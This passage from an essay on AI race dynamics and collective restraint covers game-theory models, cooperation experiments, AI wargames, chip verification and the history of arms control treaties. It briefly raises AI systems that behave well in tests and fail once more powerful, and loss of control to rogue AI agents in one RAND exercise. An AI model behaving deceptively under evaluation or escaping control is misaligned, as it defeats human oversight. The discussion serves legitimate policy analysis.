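The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which favours racing. If one racer creates a 20% risk and two create a 30% risk, joining the race is worth −2.3 and staying out is worth −2. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does. If one racer creates a risk of only 2% but two create 15%, each developer wants to race only if the other doesn't. This is the game of chicken, which the EA Foundation lists alongside the assurance game as a classic social dilemma. Each side may try to look unstoppable so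 that the other backs down, and if both do this, they may both race.

### How competition could make developers careless

A second team in the race to build AI likely adds danger, because a team with a rival close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety work rational teams would skip.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

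A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability matters much more than skimping on safety, so skimping rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

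s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both e and μ at 1, s is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of ability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
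|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it, so it can be more careful when its lead is large. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble by cutting safety. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if capability matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

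Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to their model's state of ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Public benchmarks have since removed much of that ignorance. A company can now learn within days of a rival's release how far ahead or behind it is, and in the model this knowledge increases the risk.

Secrecy is not necessarily safer in general. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to compete. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and they suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared aims. Learning how capable a rival is may encourage a team to cut corners, but evidence that the rival is careful might reassure the team enough to slow down.

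The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, no government regulator, and no warning accident that might frighten everyone. A reader argued in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, that teams may need some safety to build an AI that works in the real world at all. This is right for faults that customers notice, but the need for a working product gives less protection against a system that behaves well in tests and everyday use and then fails once it has more power.

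According to *AI race*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, the model fits any technology for which the first developer gets most of the benefit and relaxing precautions speeds up development. The article also raises the danger that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely, which the model leaves out.

### Acting alone with good intentions

Restraint can also fail among people who want only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step that affects all of them. Suppose that the step is releasing a powerful AI model, and that it would in fact do more harm than good. Each developer makes an honest estimate, but some estimates are too optimistic, and a single optimist is enough for the release to happen. If each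 of N developers has a chance m of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

Even if no developer is reckless, one may still get it wrong. If each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty.

One of their historical examples is the Australian rabbit. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

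The assumption of independent errors probably makes the AI figures too high. Leading developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. But when a wrongful release did happen, none of them would object to it.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that actors in this position should be more cautious than their own estimates suggest. One of their calculations assumes that errors in these estimates are as large as the usual differences in value between initiatives. In that case, an actor that knows three others could also act should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. The actors could also vote and accept the majority's decision. Neither remedy restrains someone who has decided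 to go ahead regardless.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If five states must all ratify a worthwhile treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41% of the time. Letting a treaty take effect without unanimous ratification would help, but only if the states that stay out can't ruin it.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, yet Daniel Ellsberg is now famous for doing it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession. It is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity. But people can usually correct a bad leak or a bad invention, so past cases are weak evidence about a step that nobody could undo.

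### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, which compares augmented people to enlarged birds, also sorts strategies by how much cooperation they need.

- A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, money and determination to complete a particular task.
- A majority strategy needs most of a parliament, an electorate or the world's states, and can work even if some refuse.
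- A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majority strategies sometimes succeed after decades of effort, and that local ones are usually the most practical, since raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing world politics. He argued that speeding up a good technology is a local task, slowing down a dangerous one needs a majority, and halting one completely tends to need everyone.

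Whether it is enough for most AI developers to be careful depends on how much damage a single system could do. If many safe AIs could protect people from a few dangerous ones, a careful majority would be enough, and laws could help. If one uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity, it would not be. Yudkowsky thought no political decision could change which of these is true, because it is a fact about AI itself.

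He preferred the local strategy of making sure that the first powerful AI is safe. This requires no cooperation because only one team has to succeed, but several teams may each believe that they are the right one. Each then has a reason to get there first, so they end up in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, which can make cooperation harder for everyone else.

Unanimity is also more achievable if only a few actors can build the dangerous system. Getting several companies and their host governments to agree is very difficult, but it is possible, unlike getting every programmer in the world to agree.

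### Will anyone choose the future?

In *Will humanity choose its future?* (2023), the philosopher Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that unchecked competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their populations were larger and won the fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming.

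Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could forbid practices that give their users an advantage but that people don't want. States could do the same without a government, through strong coordination among themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

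P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed.

For example, someone who puts these at 80%, 70% and 70% should give an evolutionary future at least a 39% chance. To lower that minimum to 5% with three equal probabilities, they would have to give each condition a 63% chance of appearing when the earlier ones hadn't. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but argues that people need to be quite confident about at least one of the conditions to dismiss an evolutionary future.

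The argument covers a very long period, so it doesn't show that competition will defeat restraint in the next ten years. Assadi accepts that modern societies often keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects that their freedom to do so may not last, since it depends on wealth well above subsistence and on technology changing too quickly for the most competitive way of life to spread everywhere. A future shaped by evolutionary competition needn't be bad. A state that used its lead in AI to conquer the world would end the competition without any collective restraint.

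### Playing the game more than once

Most developers deal with each other repeatedly. They release model after model, and a company that breaks an agreement this year may need its rivals' cooperation next year. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was a very simple program called Tit for Tat, which cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod then ran a second tournament with more than 60 entries. The entrants knew the result of the first, but Tit for Tat won again.

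With the payoffs above, repetition can encourage restraint even when racing carries no risk of catastrophe. Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, then races forever. A developer that races first gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If w is the chance that each round leads to another, restraint is at least as good as racing when w is at least one third.

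This assumes that developers discover cheating immediately. If they need three rounds to notice it, the cheater collects the extra 1 three times before the losses begin, and w must be at least 69%. Secret projects therefore weaken the threat of retaliation.

Competition over AI may also have a last round. If a developer expects its next system to give it a permanent lead, it has no later rounds to worry about, and its rivals can guess that it expects this. Repeated play therefore best supports agreements that begin well before anyone believes they are close to winning.

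Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, studied communities that had solved similar problems themselves. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people will ruin a shared resource unless a state controls it or divides it into private property. Assadi describes one of Ostrom's counterexamples, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place every day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored each other and needed no outside enforcer.

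In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified features that lasting arrangements of this kind tend to share. It is clear who may use the resource. The users help to write the rules, and the rules suit local conditions. Someone accountable to the users watches for cheating, and penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. There is a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities let the users organise themselves.

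An agreement on AI could have some of these features. The frontier developers are few enough to know who belongs to the group, and they could help write the rules, which they would understand better than legislators do. Monitoring is much harder, because anyone can see a boat in the wrong place but a training run looks like any other work in a data centre. Small first penalties make sense for a fisher who takes an extra day's catch, but not if a developer's first serious offence could be catastrophic.

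### Chips and verification

Hardware offers the best prospect for monitoring AI. In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that regulating computers could prevent AI, because computers, unlike plutonium, are everywhere, and laptops eventually match the supercomputers of earlier years. But he accepted that institutions might be able to control a small number of extremely expensive machines. Companies now train frontier models on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

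Few companies can make those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this concentration makes computing power easier to control than data or ideas. Governments can detect large data centres, count chips, and keep chips from particular buyers.

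Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of how it had trained the model. Inspectors could take a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the records. They would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

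Control over chips will weaken if developers learn to build equally capable systems with fewer of them. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. Four years later it would take about 1,200, and many more organisations could build one. A country shut out of the chip supply chain also has a strong reason to develop its own supply chain. The concentration of chip supply may therefore give governments some years to reach an agreement, but may not make that agreement last.

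Verification has to work against experts who are trying to defeat it. Assadi gives an example from a 2015 programming contest that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament organisation, helped design. Contestants wrote software that inspectors would use to check that an object was a real nuclear warhead before its owner got credit for dismantling it. The code had to look innocent to expert judges but let fakes through. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Two governments that jointly built a monitoring system for AI chips would have to worry about the same trick.

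Inspections can also reveal too much. Assadi notes that a state may be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without showing the enemy how to destroy them. An AI developer has a similar problem if proving that it follows the rules means showing a rival its methods. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing anything else, might eventually help, but they can't show that a developer has declared all its computers.

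Even perfect inspections would only reveal cheating, and somebody would still have to act on it. Assadi discusses a proposal for states to deposit large sums before a treaty begins and forfeit them if they break it. But no deposit is likely to outweigh a permanent lead in AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies instead on a threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that tried to get superintelligence for itself would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. In the game without catastrophe, if sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one in four. The threat needs no treaty, but rivals have to find the project in time, and the state they attack might retaliate with more than a cyberattack.

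## Laboratory games and wargames about collective restraint

People don't always choose what game theory recommends. They may trust a rival without good reason, or race when they would gain more by holding back. Experimenters have tested this by having volunteers play games for real money, usually games that represent climate change. At least one recent experiment is about AI, and officials and researchers have also acted out AI crises in wargames.

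### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every member anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the members kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. The experimenters spent the contributions on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody got them back.

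The target came to €20 a person. The two middle columns show how much each member could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing the rest | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, people did better by keeping their money, so missing the target didn't show a failure to cooperate. At 50%, they had no financial reason to prefer either outcome. Only the groups facing a 90% risk clearly gained by reaching the target, and half of them missed it, even though all the members knew the risk and could see each other's payments after every round. The groups that missed it had collected about €113 on average, so about €1 more from each member would have been enough.

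As in an assurance game, restraint was more common when the danger was greater. But agreeing about the danger didn't guarantee restraint, because each player could still hope that somebody else would pay the last few euros.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in that game knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups also cooperated well when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster was.

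A follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), measured how much uncertainty it takes to make collective action fail. The experiment put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten more costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid five cents to every member of the group, including the contributor, so a €1 chip had a net cost of 95 cents. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold from it after they had contributed.

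Suppose the range is R chips wide and the group's total is already inside it. One more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. This covers the 95 cents only if R is below 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that groups could cooperate when the range was 145–155 but not when it was 140–160.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
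|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | n/a | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | none for certain; one group had a small chance | 18% |

Even with the widest range, an extra €1 chip was worth €2 to the ten players together. The group lost out because the player who paid for it got only a tenth of that benefit.

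This is bad news for restraint on AI, since nobody can say how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. A company that skips one training run bears the whole loss but perhaps removes only a small part of a risk that everyone shares. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises later experiments, adds that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. It also considers warning signals that might narrow the range where the threshold could lie. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities could do the same for AI developers. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that warnings can be wrong and may come too late for anyone to act on them.

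Their formula also gives some reason for hope, because the widest range of possible thresholds at which cooperation can hold is proportional to the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, and cooperation would be possible even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. A developer who expected an AI disaster to kill everyone would have much more to lose than these students, so uncertainty about the danger point might not stop it from holding back. However, the experiment didn't test larger losses, and this reasoning applies only to developers who believe in the danger.

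Chips also count toward a shared total, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. Careful AI developers couldn't make up for a careless one if a single uncontrolled system were enough to cause the disaster.

Developers also don't know how much time they have. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, studied groups that didn't know when they had to reach their target. This uncertainty made people respond more to what others had given, but also made contributions more unequal. Reciprocity helps if some people start generously, but it can also spread a refusal to contribute.

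The students' success rates are weak evidence about governments and companies. The students played for small sums and had no way to inspect each other or sign a binding agreement. Governments can negotiate for years and offer rewards or threaten sanctions. They may also fear military defeat, which none of these games included. The calculation about the last chip applies to governments more easily than the success rates do, because a government can also be tempted to leave an expensive step to somebody else.

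### Talking, punishing and sharing the burden

Barrett and Dannenberg's players announced non-binding pledges before they paid. Nearly everyone kept their pledges when the threshold was certain, but few did when it was most uncertain. Promises therefore seem most useful among people who already want to cooperate as long as others do.

Even very limited communication can help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people in a game much like Milinski's, with a target of 20 units per person. In some groups, members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, and this made them more willing to act. In the assurance game, such messages could raise a player's estimate of how likely the others are to hold back, although rival developers would have more reason to lie than these volunteers did.

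Punishment can sustain cooperation even when each person would earn more by not cooperating. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) had people contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group. Contributions fell over the rounds when players couldn't punish each other. When they could pay to reduce the earnings of members who gave little, contributions rose, and groups that kept the same members got close to full cooperation.

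In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin argues that cooperators should be able to punish defectors without ceasing to cooperate themselves. Tit for Tat can't do this, because its only punishment is to defect too. In an AI race, that would mean answering one dangerous project with another. Cutting off a defector's supply of chips would be safer, provided the others find out what it is doing and control chips it needs. Irwin also recommends better and faster public information about who is cooperating.

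AI developers are far from equal, so it matters who makes the sacrifices. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's game at 90% risk but gave some groups unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. The poorer players contributed a disproportionate share. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, another experiment with unequal players, also reported disproportionate contributions by the poor. A group pooling money can still reach its target when poorer players give more, but smaller AI developers can't make up for a leader that refuses to slow down.

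Cooperation may also be easier to start in small groups. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared single groups of nine with groups divided into three teams of three, all with the same collective target of €180. The results favour Elinor Ostrom's idea that cooperation can grow out of smaller groups. The leading AI companies could agree among themselves before every government joins, but a rival outside the agreement could still undermine it.

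### An AI race in the laboratory

The most direct experiment on AI racing is Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied companies split the prize.

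A winner that had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, and more often if they had shown a taste for risk in an earlier test. The results supported neither prediction. People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%.

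The rules rewarded this apparent recklessness. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, against a rival who always plays safe, a company that also plays safe in every round earns 9 units and half the prize, for a total of 59. If it makes one unsafe choice and avoids a setback, it wins the whole prize and has 110.4 units. At the 90% maximum, its chance of a setback is one ninth of 90%, or 10%, so it can expect about 99 units. At the 60% maximum, it can expect about 103. A player who wanted to earn as much as possible therefore had a strong reason to race a little, and that incentive was nearly the same at both risk levels.

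Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. In their main comparisons, when the two companies were level and the player's own last choice had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were a little under twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. This fits the theory that one developer's carelessness spreads to others. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the players' earlier choices affected both sides, so the pattern doesn't prove that one unsafe move caused the next.

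The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were ahead after two safe choices were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

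The risk in this experiment also fell only on the company that took it. A developer that risks a disaster for everyone has less reason to be careful, because others bear most of the harm. On the other hand, the two players couldn't negotiate, and no regulator could stop them. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. A version in which one unsafe company could ruin both would better test whether people restrain themselves when they share the danger.

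### What happens in wargames

Wargames replace the fixed choices of a laboratory game with discussion. *Intelligence Rising* is one of the longest-running on AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules the next year. Its facilitators, who oversaw 43 games up to 2024, reported that players repeatedly reached international agreements but also kept finding weak points in them. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could upset a race that one side seemed to be winning.

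TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The session shows one plausible way a race over AI could become a military crisis, but not how likely that is, because the moderator decided how the embargo affected the odds.

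RAND has run shorter exercises in which players act as senior American officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one of them. The players first learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

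Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The theory of racing predicts this when the prize is large. The exercise couldn't show whether an agreement was possible, because nobody in it could accept or refuse one on China's behalf.

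Many players also wanted the government to get better at judging technical claims. They had to decide quickly whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had AGI. A different RAND scenario, about competitors seeking AI-designed biological weapons, led to similar requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants and proposed better monitoring of proliferation and earlier warning of biological threats.

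Some exercises start after prevention has failed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of an exercise in which players respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players' decisions may help governments prepare for a loss of control, but provide little evidence about whether governments would have held back beforehand.

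RAND has run many games but relatively few of each scenario. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, or about six per scenario. Each run lasted two hours and had about 13 players on average, based on a total of more than 1,400 player hours. RAND now says on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of games, and describes them as a way to prepare decision-makers for crises.

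Six runs are too few to estimate how often something happens. If none of them ended in an agreement, the true rate within that game could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs would narrow this range, but the rate still wouldn't be a forecast for the real world, because the designers choose who takes part, what information they get and which actions they can take. Players also know that nobody will die, and some may try a bold move out of curiosity.

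A game's starting assumptions can affect its outcome as much as the players' choices do. One version of the AI Futures tabletop exercise begins with an American government that is unusually competent and worried about AI, and that leads an international agreement to pause. After a different game in the same series, a player thought China could have done better by seeking a deal earlier and more forcefully. To learn what makes agreement more likely, researchers could run the same scenario many times and randomly vary one feature, such as whether the two sides can inspect each other's data centres.

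## The historical record of restraining dangerous technology

The historical record is better evidence than wargames, which can't show how often governments keep real agreements. Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties and have tried to limit several technologies that could kill many people.

### How often treaties work

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a statistical review of research on treaties. They searched about 24,000 records for studies measuring the effects of treaties among three or more countries. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. These covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' interview with Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?*

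Treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

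Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is bad news for any AI agreement that would rely on reporting alone. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, which is more encouraging, since few countries have frontier AI developers.

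Trade treaties may work well because members can easily punish violations. A country that raises tariffs illegally can expect its partners to raise theirs, but one that secretly builds weapons faces no penalty until others find out and decide to act. Governments may also accept penalties mainly when they already intend to follow the rules. Adding penalties to a treaty that governments dislike might make them refuse to sign.

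These results justify some pessimism about treaties in general, but they are weaker evidence about any particular treaty. To combine studies of very different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). For the same effect, a study with four times as much data will typically give a z-score twice as large. The combined figures therefore show how clearly the studies detected an effect, not how much good the treaties did. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war would outweigh hundreds that failed, but an average z-score can't reflect this.

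Researchers also have to estimate what countries would have done without the treaty. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there are hardly any non-members to compare them with. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that some treaties mainly attract governments that would have behaved the same way without them, which makes the treaties look more effective than they are. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract such governments and still constrain them. A treaty can also look less effective than it is, if governments join because they already have a serious problem.

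Hoffman and colleagues left out treaties between only two countries, including those that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, including both two-country and larger agreements. Nearly 40% provided for no oversight. Under others, governments could only raise concerns or report on themselves. The strictest gave independent inspectors access, and governments made 17 of these in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

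This came from a two-day research event, and it gives minor and major pacts equal weight. But technology doesn't easily explain the sudden stop after the 1990s, because inspectors' instruments didn't get worse. Wan and colleagues think rivals accept inspection when they feel very vulnerable to each other and have some mutual trust.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and it objected to the inspections and to losing its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

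Both governments understood what the weapon could do, but that wasn't enough, because each would have had to make itself vulnerable before it could be sure of the other. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of three books on the politics of technology, Chesterman (2026) describes a similar failure with aircraft. From the 1930s, some British and American thinkers wanted an international air force to keep the peace. The UN Charter of 1945 adopted a weaker version, in which countries would agree to lend forces to the Security Council, but no country has concluded such an agreement.

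The next attempt to control nuclear weapons was less ambitious. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to seek the bomb. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and later to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons for the time being, and the other members accepted IAEA inspections.

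In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. More than 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has left. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while the treaty and its inspections applied to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining.

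Kennedy was describing a fear, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure the treaty's effect. Many countries never wanted the bomb. Others relied on American protection or gave up seeking the bomb under American pressure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies with conflicting results and discusses whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. Whatever the treaty's share of the credit, most of the world has gone without a very powerful weapon for decades. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that going without it is risky for every country, because none can predict what threats it will face.

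The countries that already had nuclear weapons showed much less restraint. The NPT obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the IAEA's inspections are meant to stop weapons from spreading, and no comparable system checks progress on disarmament. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it exceeded 60,000 warheads. American and Russian cuts, many under treaties with inspections, then helped reduce it to about 12,000.

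Most of those treaties are gone. The treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) notes that the two countries have no binding limits on their nuclear weapons for the first time in more than 50 years. The limits ended as relations between the two governments changed, even though the danger remained the same.

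### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons completely but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme in secret, eventually employing tens of thousands of people.

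In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but the United States had no right to inspect the site, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

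The convention didn't fail completely. Few governments are thought to have had large germ weapons programmes since the 1990s, and none openly defends having one. But germ weapons are slow and hard to aim, so many armed forces may not have wanted them. The Soviet programme is a worrying precedent for AI because a government cheated on a huge scale even though the weapon was of doubtful use.

Chemical weapons had a longer history of visible harm. Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and a 1925 agreement banned its use but not its production. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, banned production and possession too. Members must declare their stocks and open them to inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

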